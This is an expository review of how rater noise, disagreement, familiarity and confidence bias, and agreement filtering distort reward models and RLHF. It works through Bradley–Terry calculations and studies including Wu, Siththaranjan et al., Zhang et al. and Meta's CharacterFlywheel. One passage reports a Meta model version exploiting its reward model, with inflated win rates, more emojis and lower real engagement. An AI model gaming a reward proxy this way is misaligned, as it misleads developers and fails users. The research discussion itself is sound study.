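Suppose 90% of raters find response A more interesting than response B, but one label in five records the wrong choice, whichever response the rater preferred. The share of labels that favour A is then

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 90% preference corresponds to a score gap of ln(0.9 / 0.1), or 2.20, and a 74% preference to ln(0.74 / 0.26), or 1.05. The reward model still scores A higher, but by less than half as much as it should.

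| Raters who prefer A | Labels that favour A after 20% errors | True score gap | Learned score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 56% | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| 75% | 65% | 1.10 | 0.62 |
| 90% | 74% | 2.20 | 1.05 |
| 99% | 79% | 4.60 | 1.35 |

If fewer than half the labels are wrong, random errors pull the share of labels favouring each story towards 50% but not past it, so the stories stay in the right order. But large gaps shrink more than small ones. A story that 99% of readers prefer to its rival should score 2.4 points more than one that 90% prefer to the same rival. With these errors it scores only 0.3 points more, so the reward model rates a gripping story only slightly higher than a fairly good one.

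Smaller gaps also mean that training changes the language model less, because the penalty for drifting from the original model stays the same size. If every gap halved, a developer could compensate by halving β, the weight of that penalty, but no single β would compensate if the gaps shrank by different amounts.

Errors also make each label less informative. On a pair that divides raters 60–40, they cut the majority's lead over an even split from 10 percentage points to 6. Identifying the more popular response then takes about 1 / 0.6², or 2.8, times as many labels.

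### Reversing labels on purpose

Wu, whose choice-blindness experiment showed that people often miss a swapped choice, also tested how wrong labels affect reward models. The training data were Anthropic's 160,800 helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, which record general preference rather than interest. Wu reversed 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels at random and trained two small reward models, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters, several times at each level.

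For the smaller model, the average score gap between chosen and rejected responses halved when about 16% of labels were corrupted. For the larger model, it halved at about 33%, a figure interpolated because Wu tested nothing between 30% and 50%. The Bradley–Terry formula predicts that the gap will halve at 25% for pairs that divide opinion almost evenly and at 19% for a 90–10 pair, so neither result is far from the predictions. Wu suggests that larger models may tolerate more errors, but two models are too few to establish that. Wu also estimates that 10% to 15% of the original labels were already wrong, so the total error rate at each halving point was higher.

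Reversing 10% of the training labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points on 8,552 test pairs whose labels were unchanged. Reversing 20% lowered it by 2.5 points and reversing 30% by 4.5. Accuracy fell to chance only when 50% were reversed. The formula leads us to expect this, because accuracy depends on which score is higher and not on the size of the gap.

A reward model's accuracy can stay nearly the same while many of its individual choices change. With 10% of labels reversed, the model picked a different winner than the original model did on 11% of test pairs. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, so roughly 6% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right. Some of these choices would probably have changed even if the model had been retrained on the original labels.

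Which pairs were mislabeled mattered more than how many. Wu reversed the labels on either the 30% of pairs with the largest score gaps or the 30% with the smallest. Reversing the clear pairs left the signal largely intact, while reversing the close pairs nearly destroyed it. With the close pairs reversed, the smaller model picked a different winner on 40% of test pairs, almost as bad as the 44% from reversing half of all labels at random.

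This matters for ratings of interest, where many pairs are probably close. But Wu reversed every label in the chosen group, which is more harmful than careless rating. Raters who click at random on close pairs get about half of them "wrong", so their labels cancel out, whereas Wu's reversed labels consistently trained the model to prefer the response that raters had rejected.

As more labels were reversed, the scores depended more on length. The correlation between a response's score and its length rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.22 with 10% reversed and 0.29 with 30%. The 0.39 that Wu highlights for 50% is a rank correlation, while the others are ordinary correlations; the ordinary correlation at 50% is 0.15. The safest reading is that dependence on length nearly doubled with 30% of labels reversed, and that the model trained on 50% reversed labels, though useless, still tended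 to rank responses by length.

Finally, Wu had a language model write 64 responses to each of 200 prompts and used each reward model to select the response it scored highest. The reward model trained on the original labels then scored all the selected responses. Its own selections beat a random choice by 0.335 points, while those of the model trained with 50% of the labels reversed were no better than random. But every reward model's top score rose as the number of candidates grew. This rise is no evidence that the responses are improving, because the highest of 64 arbitrary numbers is usually larger than the highest of two.

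### Opposed tastes

Unlike random error, taste depends on the rater. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies the effects of "hidden context", which is anything that affects the labels but isn't given to the reward model as input, such as the rater's identity, a passing mood, or the rater's own reading of the criterion.

A reward model fitted to pooled comparisons provably ranks responses by their average win rate, the share of comparisons a response wins against all the others. In elections, this rule is known as the Borda count. The proof assumes unlimited labels, pairs drawn evenly at random, and a reward model that can give each response any score. The result applies to any criterion, including interest.

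At the best fit, each response's predicted wins, added up over all its opponents, equal its actual wins. Raising a response's score raises its predicted wins, and all responses face the same pool of opponents, so a response with more actual wins must have a higher score.

Suppose A is a strange experimental story, B is a well-made mystery and C is a plain anecdote. From most to least interesting, 60% of raters rank them A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A.

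| Comparison | Raters who choose the first story | Prediction of the fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

A wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the others, so its average win rate is 0.6. B wins 40% of its comparisons with A and 100% with C, so its average is 0.7, and C's is 0.2. (The formula in the paper also counts each response against itself as half a win, which gives B 0.63 and A 0.57, but the order is the same.) The reward model therefore gives the mystery (B) the highest score, although most raters find the experimental story (A) more interesting. More labels would not correct this, because no set of three scores can reproduce all three percentages.

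The order of A and B also depends on C, the plain anecdote. Without it, A would beat B 60–40 and score higher. A developer can therefore reverse the order of two responses by adding a third that no rater ranks first. If the pool contained many plain anecdotes, B would win nearly all its comparisons, while A's win rate would stay at 0.6.

The mystery may be a sensible choice if a chatbot has to give everyone the same story, because nobody ranks it last. But a language model trained on these scores would learn to write well-made mysteries for everyone, including the majority who would prefer something stranger.

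Real training data only roughly meet the proof's assumptions. Developers often collect a single pair of responses per prompt, and the reward model has to generalise across prompts. The theorem is therefore a guide to the direction of pooling's effect, but it doesn't predict the result for a particular dataset.

#### What comparisons leave out

Average win rates also don't measure how strongly each rater prefers one version over another. Suppose one version of an article includes a digression that 40% of readers would rate 9 out of 10 for interest and 60% would rate 4, while everyone would rate the plain version 5. The digression raises average interest from 5 to 6, but the version with it loses the comparison 60–40. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when there is hidden context, no method can always recover the order of average values from comparisons alone. Ratings can in principle,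 if raters use the scale the same way.

A reward model learns to rank responses by their average rating if raters' deviations from that average are independent and have the same distribution for every response. Careless errors may come close to meeting these conditions. Differences in taste probably don't, since opinions of an experimental story are likely to vary more than opinions of a plain one.

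The voting rule can also reward dishonesty. In the example, the 60% who like the experimental story best could falsely say they prefer the anecdote to the mystery. The mystery's average would fall to 0.4 and the anecdote's would rise to 0.5, so the experimental story would come first with 0.6. Paid raters rarely care enough about the result to do this, but users rating a product they rely on might.

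#### Mixing two criteria

In the study's experiment with language models, Siththaranjan and colleagues examined the effect of combining labels based on different criteria. Half of Anthropic's comparisons concern helpfulness and half concern harmlessness. The researchers trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested the models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

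| Training labels | Preferred the harmful answer | Picked the more helpful answer on ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model accepted far more harmful answers than the harmlessness model. Something similar could happen if some raters took "interesting" to mean surprising and others took it to mean useful. The developer couldn't train a separate model for each meaning, because nobody would know which meaning each label reflected.

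Siththaranjan and colleagues also trained a model that predicts a range of scores for each response instead of a single score. They measured how much of the variation in those scores came from differences between responses rather than hidden context. The share was 0.89 for helpfulness and 0.77 for harmlessness, but 0.53 for the combined labels. A developer could use the same measure to look for hidden disagreement in labels of how interesting a response is, although it wouldn't reveal what the disagreement was about.

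### Confident text

When a criterion gives raters little guidance, they may also agree only because they all rely on whatever is easy to notice. *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested this with summaries, product descriptions and how-to answers. One group of crowd workers scored overall quality from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they thought important, and another group marked specific errors. Neither group rated how interesting the texts were.

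In a first experiment, refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Raters also sometimes saw a response that a model had written for a different request. They marked these off-topic responses as having more factual errors, even though the responses were no less accurate. A poor overall impression seems to have affected how raters judged accuracy.

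The researchers then used hidden instructions to make the models write more or less assertively, and in more or less complex language. A third group of raters confirmed that the style had changed. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers themselves checked 300 examples for each type of error. Crowd workers missed factual errors in general, but missed more in assertive text and fewer in cautious text.

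Quality scores correlated with assertiveness scores at 0.68 and with complexity scores at 0.53. Hosking and colleagues note that the cause could run in either direction, since good responses may sound more assured. The finding about missed errors is stronger evidence of bias, because it comes from comparing the workers' answers with a separate check.

If raters reward confidence, training on their ratings should make models sound more confident. The study offers preliminary evidence of this. At the same quality score, Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, sounded more assertive than Command 52B, which Cohere had fine-tuned on preference scores without that step. The two models also differ in size, data and much else, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the training method. Two of the study's three researchers worked at Cohere.

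Labels for how interesting a response is may be even more vulnerable to this bias. An unexpected fact can make a response interesting only if the reader believes it, but the reader may also believe a confident falsehood. A rater who doesn't check will then prefer the falsehood to a more cautious true statement.

### Familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that raters prefer the familiar, a tendency they call typicality bias. They base this on psychological findings that people tend to like things they have met before and to judge easily processed text as truer and better. Such a bias would be a particular problem for a criterion that is supposed to reward the unexpected.

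They use the bias to explain mode collapse, in which a trained model gives a narrow range of responses even when many others would be acceptable. In one example, when a model was asked five times for a joke about cars, it told the same pun about a fork in the road every time.

#### The reward equation

Zhang and colleagues write the reward for a response y to a prompt x as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

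Here r_true is the response's true quality, and π_ref is the probability that the base model gives the response before any training on preferences. That probability stands in for familiarity, because a base model has learned which text is common. The weight α measures the bias. If α is positive, the more familiar of two equally good responses gets a higher reward. The last term, ε, is noise that depends only on the prompt.

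To estimate α, the researchers used HelpSteer, an earlier NVIDIA dataset in which people rated responses for correctness and helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of responses that had the same prompt and the same correctness rating, and tested whether the more probable response got the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated α as 0.57 using probabilities from the base model Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 using those from the base model GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07.

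A response that was one standard deviation more typical than the alternative won about 59% of the time. This is strong evidence of a moderate bias, but in judgements of helpfulness rather than interest. Equally correct responses can also differ in quality. Clear writing may be both more helpful and more probable, in which case part of α reflects a sensible judgement.

In four other datasets, the preferred response was the more probable one in 54% to 62% of pairs, depending on the dataset and base model. GPT-4 labeled one of these datasets and another mixes human and automatic labels, so only the other two are evidence about human preferences. The responses in each pair also weren't matched for correctness.

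#### Why training sharpens the bias

When a developer trains a language model on a reward with a penalty for drift, the ideal result gives each response a probability proportional to

π_ref × exp(r / β)

If we substitute the reward equation, the bias term becomes another power of π_ref:

π_ref^γ × exp(r_true / β), where γ = 1 + α / β

With no bias, γ is 1, and equally good responses keep their original proportions. When α is positive, γ is greater than 1, and probability shifts among them from the rare responses to the likely ones. Zhang and colleagues describe the bias as a tie-breaker that favors the most typical joke when many are equally good.

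The amount of sharpening is harder to predict. The equation applies α to the log-probability of the whole response, but the researchers estimated α from the average log-probability per token. For responses of the same length, using their estimate in the equation therefore requires dividing it by the number of tokens. The table shows the difference this makes for two equally good responses, one of which the base model writes three times as often as the other.

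| Assumption | γ | Share of the more typical response |
|---|---|---|
| No bias | 1 | 75% |
| α = 0.57 for the whole response, β = 0.1 | 6.7 | 99.9% |
| The same bias per token, 20-token joke, β = 0.1 | 1.29 | 80% |
| The same bias per token, 20-token joke, β = 0.01 | 3.85 | 99% |
| The same bias per token, 200-token story, β = 0.1 | 1.03 | 76% |

By this calculation, the bias can produce near-total repetition of short jokes if the penalty for drift is very weak. With a stronger penalty or a longer text, its effect is mild. The estimate supports Zhang and colleagues' claim that raters' taste for the familiar contributes to mode collapse, but not the claim that this taste is always the main cause.

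Yun, An and colleagues report in *The Price of Format* that the templates used to mark turns in a chat also make responses more alike, even when the model samples with high randomness. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that models can also be more varied than the text they should match, and that training on example responses can make them more or less varied. It doesn't dispute the bias in preference labels, but it shows that the loss of variety isn't inevitable.

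Zhang and colleagues' remedy changes the prompt rather than the labels. They ask the model for several responses with a probability for each, and report 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity in creative writing as with an ordinary request. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that this did no better than asking for all the answers at once. On simple questions with up to 100 answers from GPT-4o, the original version of the prompt reached 78% coverage, against 93% when asking for all the answers at once. These results count against the remedy but have little bearing on whether raters prefer familiar text.

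#### Labels meant to reward the unexpected

An instruction to reward surprise could offset the bias. Suppose raters who judge interest give unexpected responses extra credit, with weight δ. The exponent becomes

γ = 1 + (α − δ) / β

If δ is larger than α, training makes unusual responses more common. If δ is smaller, training still favours typical responses, even though every rater was told to reward unexpected ones. The estimates of α come from ratings of helpfulness, so we can't use them to determine which case applies to ratings of interest. A developer could find out by repeating the analysis on labels of interest, using pairs of responses that other raters consider equally well written. A negative coefficient on probability would mean that raters were rewarding unexpected responses.

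A linear term is also too simple to model interest. If Silvia is right that interest requires understanding as well as novelty, the reward should rise with novelty and then fall as the text becomes too hard to understand.

Pooling labels from many raters could lead a model to produce typical output even if none of the raters prefers the familiar. An unusual story is more likely to divide opinion, and a story that everyone ranks fairly high can have a higher average win rate than one that most people love and the rest hate. Asking raters to value surprise would not remove this effect.

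Some developers reward variety directly instead of relying on raters for it. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of training data, describes one method that adds novelty and surprise to the reward and another designed to keep good but rare responses.

### Keeping only the pairs raters agree on

If disagreement weakens the signal, one remedy is to discard the pairs that raters disagreed on. Gooding and Mansoor (2023) tested this in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, using summary comparisons that OpenAI had collected. Raters had judged general quality, not interest. In one pair, all 22 raters chose the same summary, and in another they split 11–11.

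The researchers built four training sets of 2,000 comparisons each. One contained the comparisons with the highest agreement, one contained those with the lowest, one covered a range of agreement levels, and one was a random sample. They trained a reward model with 13 billion parameters on each set and tested the models on 1,267 random comparisons. The model trained on the range of agreement levels was the most accurate, and the one trained on the lowest-agreement comparisons was clearly the worst.

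They also compared the reward models' scores with experts' ratings of news summaries. The table gives rank correlations for the most accurate version of each model.

| Training set | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Spread of agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
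| Random sample | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

The reward model trained on pairs with high rater agreement did best on factual consistency, while the one trained on pairs with a range of agreement levels did best on coherence and relevance. Gooding and Mansoor suggest that raters agree most when one summary is obviously worse, so a model trained only on high-agreement pairs may learn superficial signs of quality. When they used the reward models to train a small summariser, the reward model trained on a range of agreement levels led to summaries that overlapped most with the reference summaries.

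Much of the difference between the better three sets may be chance. The researchers say that the random sample closely resembled the spread, yet the two models' correlations with factual consistency were 0.69 and 0.35. Averaged over the four qualities, the random sample did best, at 0.63, while the other two tied at 0.57. The clearest result is that training only on disputed pairs works badly, but that is no reason to remove them from an ordinary mixture.

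#### Meta's engagement labels

The more recent *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained the AI characters that people talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Raters compared responses by how engaging they were, a criterion much closer to interest. For one experiment, three raters judged each pair, and Meta trained reward models on three versions of the labels: only the unanimous pairs, all three labels for every pair, or one random label per pair.

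Each version produced two reward models. One scored each response separately, and the other read both responses and picked the better one. The table shows how often they matched the raters.

| Training labels | Separate scores, random single labels | Separate scores, unanimous pairs | Direct choice, random single labels | Direct choice, unanimous pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before this training) | 59.0% | 66.8% | 59.1% | 67.1% |
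| Unanimous pairs only | 59.0% | 70.9% | 60.6% | 72.9% |
| All labels, including conflicts | 58.9% | 70.6% | 61.5% | 72.1% |
| One random label per pair | 60.2% | 71.0% | 60.7% | 72.5% |

On the unanimous test pairs, all three versions of the labels gave almost the same accuracy. The largest difference was 0.8 points, which may be chance, since Nie and colleagues report no sample sizes or error margins for this experiment. Models trained on single labels, including the conflicting ones, did about as well as models trained on unanimous labels. Single labels are also cheaper, because a developer has to pay for three judgements of each pair to learn whether raters agree.

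The Bradley–Terry formula helps to explain this. If a share p of raters prefers A and three raters judge the pair independently, the odds that a unanimous verdict favours A are

p³ / (1 − p)³

Keeping only the pairs on which three independent labels agree cubes the odds of one response being preferred to the other, which triples the gap between their scores. A 60–40 preference becomes 77–23, and the gap grows from 0.41 to 1.22. Accuracy doesn't change, because it depends only on which response scores higher, and the filtering leaves that order the same.

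The same calculation shows that agreement among three raters is weak evidence of consensus. All three would agree on 28% of 60–40 pairs, and in 23% of those cases they would pick the less popular response.

Training hardly improved accuracy on random single labels. Nie and colleagues conclude that such labels are too noisy for testing and recommend testing on unanimous pairs instead, which makes improvement easier to detect. If half the pairs were unanimous, a four-point gain on those would add only two points to the score on the full set. But a test on unanimous pairs can't show whether a reward model has learned anything about responses that divide people, and these may include the most interesting ones.

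#### Leanings that survive the filter

Filtering by agreement does not remove a bias that raters share, and can strengthen it in the same way that it strengthens a shared taste. Suppose two replies are equally engaging, but one has an emoji, and this leads 60% of raters to choose it. Raters would choose the reply with the emoji in 60% of single labels and in 77% of unanimous labels from three raters.

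Meta dealt with such leanings separately. It filtered pairs by differences in length and number of emojis, and tracked whether stock phrases and formatting were more common in chosen responses than in rejected ones. Someone has to suspect a feature before they can check for it this way.

They didn't prevent every failure. The twelfth version of the model beat its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons on users' conversations, as scored by a reward model. Successful versions usually won 50% to 65%. On internal conversations, the twelfth version won only 43.7%. In a seven-day test with real users, engagement fell by 2.9% among those who used the characters, and the model's use of emojis had risen sharply. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had exploited the reward model where it was unreliable, and they now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning.

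Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased engagement, by up to 19.4% on the same measure. The engagement labels were noisy, but they evidently contained enough shared preference to change what users did. However, Meta's tests measured how much people used the characters, not whether people found them interesting.

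## Expert raters: fiction and exciting research ideas

A developer who is unhappy with crowd workers' labels can hire people who know the subject. Experts may label items differently because they notice things that other raters miss, but they don't necessarily agree more with one another or with their own earlier answers. A clean test would have experts and other people judge the same items for interest, with some items repeated. None of the studies below did that, so we can only compare the two groups indirectly.

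### Professional writers on novelty

Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Death of the Novel(ty)*, paid 26 professional writers to read passages of about 400 words closely. Half the passages came from fiction in the *New Yorker* and half from language models. The researchers highlighted roughly half of the expressions in each passage. The writers said whether each highlighted expression made sense on its own, whether it suited its context, and whether it was novel, meaning unusual, surprising or otherwise original. An expression counted as creative if it met all three criteria. Novelty comes close to the "unexpected" in LaMDA's definition of interest, though the writers did not judge interest itself.

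The reported agreement looks high, with a kappa of 0.78 for novelty and 0.72 for suiting the context. This version of kappa assumes that two people answering a yes-or-no question at random would agree half the time, so 0.78 means that the writers gave the same answer on about 89% of expressions. But they called only about 7% of expressions novel, and two people who did that at random would agree on

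0.07² + 0.93² = 87%

Agreement measured against that baseline is (0.89 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87), or about 0.15, and the same calculation for context gives about 0.05. Saakyan and colleagues chose their version to avoid the kappa paradox, but the rare answer is the one that matters here, as it is with labels of interest. The counts also suggest low agreement. Only about 600 of the writers' 8,618 judgements (7%) were "novel", and these covered 589 different expressions. Two writers can therefore seldom have picked the same expression as novel, and they agreed mainly about which expressions were ordinary.

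Their labels also differ from a statistical measure of surprise. The writers were more likely to judge an expression creative if it was made of rarer word sequences, but they judged 91% of the rarest quarter of expressions not creative. Some expressions they found creative used very common sequences, such as "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers." A developer who rewarded improbable text would therefore mostly reward expressions that these writers did not find creative.

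#### Do experts and the public want the same things?

To see which qualities predict preference, Saakyan and colleagues had GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, mark the novel and ill-fitting expressions in two further sets of texts. In one set, three expert writers compared imitations of famous authors written by people with creative-writing training and by language models. In the other, users of a public website compared texts by two language models. Each set had 450 comparisons, in which raters chose the text they preferred overall. The table shows how a fixed increase in each score changed a text's odds of being preferred.

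| GPT-5's score | Experts | Crowd |
|---|---|---|
| More novel expressions | × 1.88 (p = 0.014) | × 1.24 (p = 0.054) |
| More expressions that don't suit the context | × 0.95 (p = 0.83) | × 0.77 (p = 0.020) |

Both the expert writers and the crowd tended to prefer more novel texts, though the tendency was only marginal for the crowd. Only the crowd tended to disfavour texts with expressions that fit the context poorly. It would be surprising if expert writers really didn't care whether an expression fits. GPT-5 was poor at finding the misfits that the professionals had marked. It scored about 14 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms, compared with about 41 for novel expressions.

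The experts' figure for context is also imprecise. The data are consistent with a true value anywhere from about 0.6 to 1.5, which includes the crowd's 0.77. The experts' range for novelty includes the crowd's value too. The two groups also read different texts, so the study doesn't establish that experts and the public have different tastes.

### Trained readers and closely matched stories

Raters trained to use the same criteria can still have different preferences. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven undergraduates in English and psychology, chosen from 70 applicants, learned to judge stories on five criteria, including engagement. They then read 60 pairs of stories, each 400 to 600 words long. Both stories in a pair had the same premise, but one came from a model that reasons before answering and the other from a model that doesn't.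 Each student chose a winner on every criterion and overall, for a total of 2,520 comparisons.

| Criterion | Two readers agree | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 59.1% | 0.185 |
| Provoking emotion | 54.1% | 0.082 |
| Engagement | 53.3% | 0.061 |
| Overall preference | 51.9% | 0.038 |
| Authenticity | 52.5% | 0.037 |
| Narrative complexity | 52.1% | 0.018 |

On engagement, the criterion closest to interest, two trained readers agreed barely more often than chance. Earlier raters using the same five criteria had reached an alpha of about 0.72, but their stories, written by people and by models from 2023, differed much more in quality. The two values aren't strictly comparable because the earlier raters gave scores instead of making comparisons, but the drop is very large. Differences in quality also help to explain why the professionals in the study by Motwani and colleagues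 agreed much more often, since one story in each of their pairs came from a model that had received further training.

Differences in taste may explain part of the students' disagreement. One student chose the reasoning model's story overall in 80% of pairs and another in 37%, and the students' written comments suggest that some valued clarity while others valued emotional immediacy. But nobody judged the same pair twice, so the study can't separate individual taste from noise. The within-reader consistency that the paper mentions is about how each reader's answers on the five criteria related to her overall choice, not whether she would make the same choice again.

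Some of it is probably noise. The students could not declare a tie, so a reader with no preference still had to choose. The fastest reader took a median of 108 seconds to read each pair, about 1,000 words, and answer six questions. Even if the questions took no time, that is more than 500 words a minute, roughly twice an ordinary reading speed.

An automatic judge's scores were much more uniform. The researchers built it from several language models and chose it because its scores correlated with human ratings of the older stories at 0.65. On the new pairs, it rated the reasoning model's story as more engaging 96% of the time, compared with 54% of the students' votes. Its engagement scores fell as sentences got longer (a correlation of −0.70). The students as a group also leaned towards shorter sentences, but far less uniformly. A developer who replaced these readers with the judge would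 get consistent labels and lose nearly all evidence of the readers' disagreement.

### A score for excitement

In research, experts rate excitement directly. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited 79 researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle language, to review ideas without knowing who or what had written them. All but seven had reviewed for major AI conferences or journals. The 79 reviewers wrote 298 reviews, spending an average of 32 minutes on each.

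The ideas all concerned new ways of prompting language models. Forty-nine researchers wrote one each. A program built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, generated 4,000 short ideas per topic, removed the duplicates, and ranked the rest. The study used two groups of 49 ideas from the program. One group came from its top-ranked ideas, and one of the researchers running the study picked the other from its output. Seventeen ideas were in both groups. A language model then rewrote all the ideas, including the human ones, in the same style so that reviewers wouldn't be able to tell from the prose where each had come from.

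Reviewers scored excitement from 1 to 10 in answer to two questions: how "exciting and impactful" would the idea be "if executed as a full project", and would it change the field and be very influential? The form defined six of the ten scores.

| Score | Definition |
|---|---|
| 1 | Poor: no identifiable contribution, or "not interesting at all"; the reviewer would fight to have it rejected |
| 3 | Mediocre: marginal and very incremental |
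| 5 | Leaning negative: "interesting bits but overall not exciting enough" |
| 6 | Leaning positive: exciting enough for a major AI conference, despite some weaknesses |
| 8 | Exciting: would bring major progress or a deeper understanding |
| 10 | Transformative: would change the field profoundly and deserve a best-paper award |

These definitions give reviewers a common scale, but they combine several judgments. A reviewer could find an idea exciting but expect it to influence nobody. Choosing between a 5 and a 6 also requires a prediction about a conference committee. LaMDA's raters, by contrast, only had to say whether a response would catch someone's attention.

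#### How exciting the ideas looked

The table gives the average of all reviews in each group.

| Criterion | Human ideas | AI ideas, program's choice | AI ideas, researcher's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

AI ideas looked more exciting than human ones, though the evidence is weaker than for novelty. Si and colleagues tested the scores in three ways. They treated each review as a separate observation, averaged the reviews of each idea, and compared the average scores that the same reviewer gave to AI and human ideas, which removes differences in strictness between reviewers. AI ideas scored higher on novelty in all three tests. On excitement, the AI ideas chosen by the researcher also scored higher in all three,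 but for those chosen by the program, the difference was not significant when the reviews were averaged by idea (p = 0.08). The human ideas may not have been the writers' best, since 37 of the 49 people came up with theirs on the spot.

Excitement correlated with the overall score more strongly than any other criterion did (0.85). Si and colleagues take this as a sign that reviewers focus on excitement and novelty. Some of the correlation probably comes from the review form, because both scales ask whether the idea deserves a place at a major conference. Feasibility had almost no correlation with excitement (−0.03), so reviewers did not find ideas less exciting when they were harder to carry out.

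#### How far the reviewers agreed

To measure agreement, the researchers randomly split each idea's reviewers in half. They used one half's scores to find the top and bottom quarters of the ideas, then checked how accurately the other half's scores separated these two groups, compared with 50% for guessing.

| Reviewers | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Research ideas in this study | 56.1% |
| Papers at NeurIPS 2021, a machine-learning conference | 66.0% |
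| Papers about language models at ICLR 2024, another | 71.9% |

The figures measure agreement about the quality of an idea or paper, not excitement specifically. Si and colleagues suggest that ideas are harder to judge than papers because reviewers can't see any results. That is plausible, but the number of reviewers also affects measured agreement. The study had about 2.3 reviews per idea, so each half of the split was usually one person. Conference papers typically receive three or four reviews, so a half can average two people's scores, which removes some of the noise.

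The comparison still gives little evidence that expertise produces agreement. These reviewers were well qualified, had detailed definitions and chose their own topics, but they were only six points better than chance at recognising the ideas their colleagues had placed at the top and the bottom. The best automatic judge in the study did worse, at 53.3%. Si and colleagues warn that even if such judges matched human agreement, they might be "trading variance for bias" by giving consistent answers that depend on irrelevant features.

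### The same ideas after someone had tried them

A rating of how exciting an idea would be is partly a forecast, which a developer can check. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each of them one idea from the first study. People had written 19 of the ideas and the AI program had written 24. Each researcher worked on the experiments for an average of 103 hours and wrote a short paper. They could adjust details such as the dataset, but could not substantially change the method. Then 58 expert reviewers wrote 181 reviews, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

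The definitions of the excitement scores stayed nearly the same, but the question changed to how exciting the paper was and whether the reviewer expected "the idea or results" to have a large impact.

| Criterion | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
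| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Excitement about the AI ideas fell by 1.76 points, while excitement about the human ideas hardly changed. A difference this large between the two changes would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.001). The AI ideas' final excitement score was 0.59 points lower than that of the human ideas, but with only 43 projects this difference is not significant.

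Luck in the first round of reviews could explain at most a small part of the fall. The 24 AI ideas started with an average score of 5.65, while the two full groups of AI ideas averaged 5.2 and 5.5. If those 24 had simply received generous reviews, new reviewers would have lowered their average by up to about half a point even without any experiments.

#### What went wrong with the forecast

Changes made while carrying out the projects explain little of the larger fall in scores for AI ideas. In the most serious change, researchers on six projects, all based on AI ideas, used an automatic evaluation instead of the planned study with human participants. One of these ideas had impressed a first-round reviewer because it included an analysis by native speakers of several languages. The second-round reviewers saw scores from a language model instead and criticised the paper for it. But when Si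 and colleagues removed all six projects, scores still fell significantly more for AI ideas than for human ideas.

The reviews suggest a better explanation. In the first round, reviewers often wrote that an idea would be exciting if the experiments succeeded. In the second round, they could see whether the experiments had succeeded, and also noticed missing comparisons, high costs and weak tests.

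The original question left it unclear whether reviewers should account for the chance that an idea would fail. Suppose a reviewer would give an idea 8 for excitement if it worked and 3 if it didn't, and thinks each outcome equally likely. She could answer 8, because the question asks about the finished project and she imagines a successful one, or 5.5, the average of the two scores. Two reviewers with the same opinion of an idea could therefore differ by 2.5 points. A form could avoid this by asking separately how likely the idea is to work and how exciting it would be if it did.

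The ambiguity can't explain the whole result, because reviewers answered the same question about human ideas and those scores held up. Another possible reason is that the AI program chose a few ideas out of thousands by how promising they looked on paper, which tends to favour ideas that look better than they are. Each human writer submitted only one idea and probably had some sense of what would work.

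*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) also concludes that ideas judged novel may seem less so once they have been carried out. The novelty scores of AI ideas did fall by about a point, which is odd, since a method doesn't become less new when it fails. Disappointing results may have led reviewers to rate everything else lower, much as off-topic answers seemed less accurate to the raters studied by Hosking and colleagues. The second-round reviewers could also count five more months of published work as prior research, but that applied equally to human ideas, whose novelty scores didn't change.

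#### Did excitement predict anything?

Excitement scores given before the experiments were a poor forecast of those given afterward. The correlation between the two was 0.21 for human ideas and −0.32 for AI ideas. A fall in average scores alone would not show this, because the ideas could still keep the same order.

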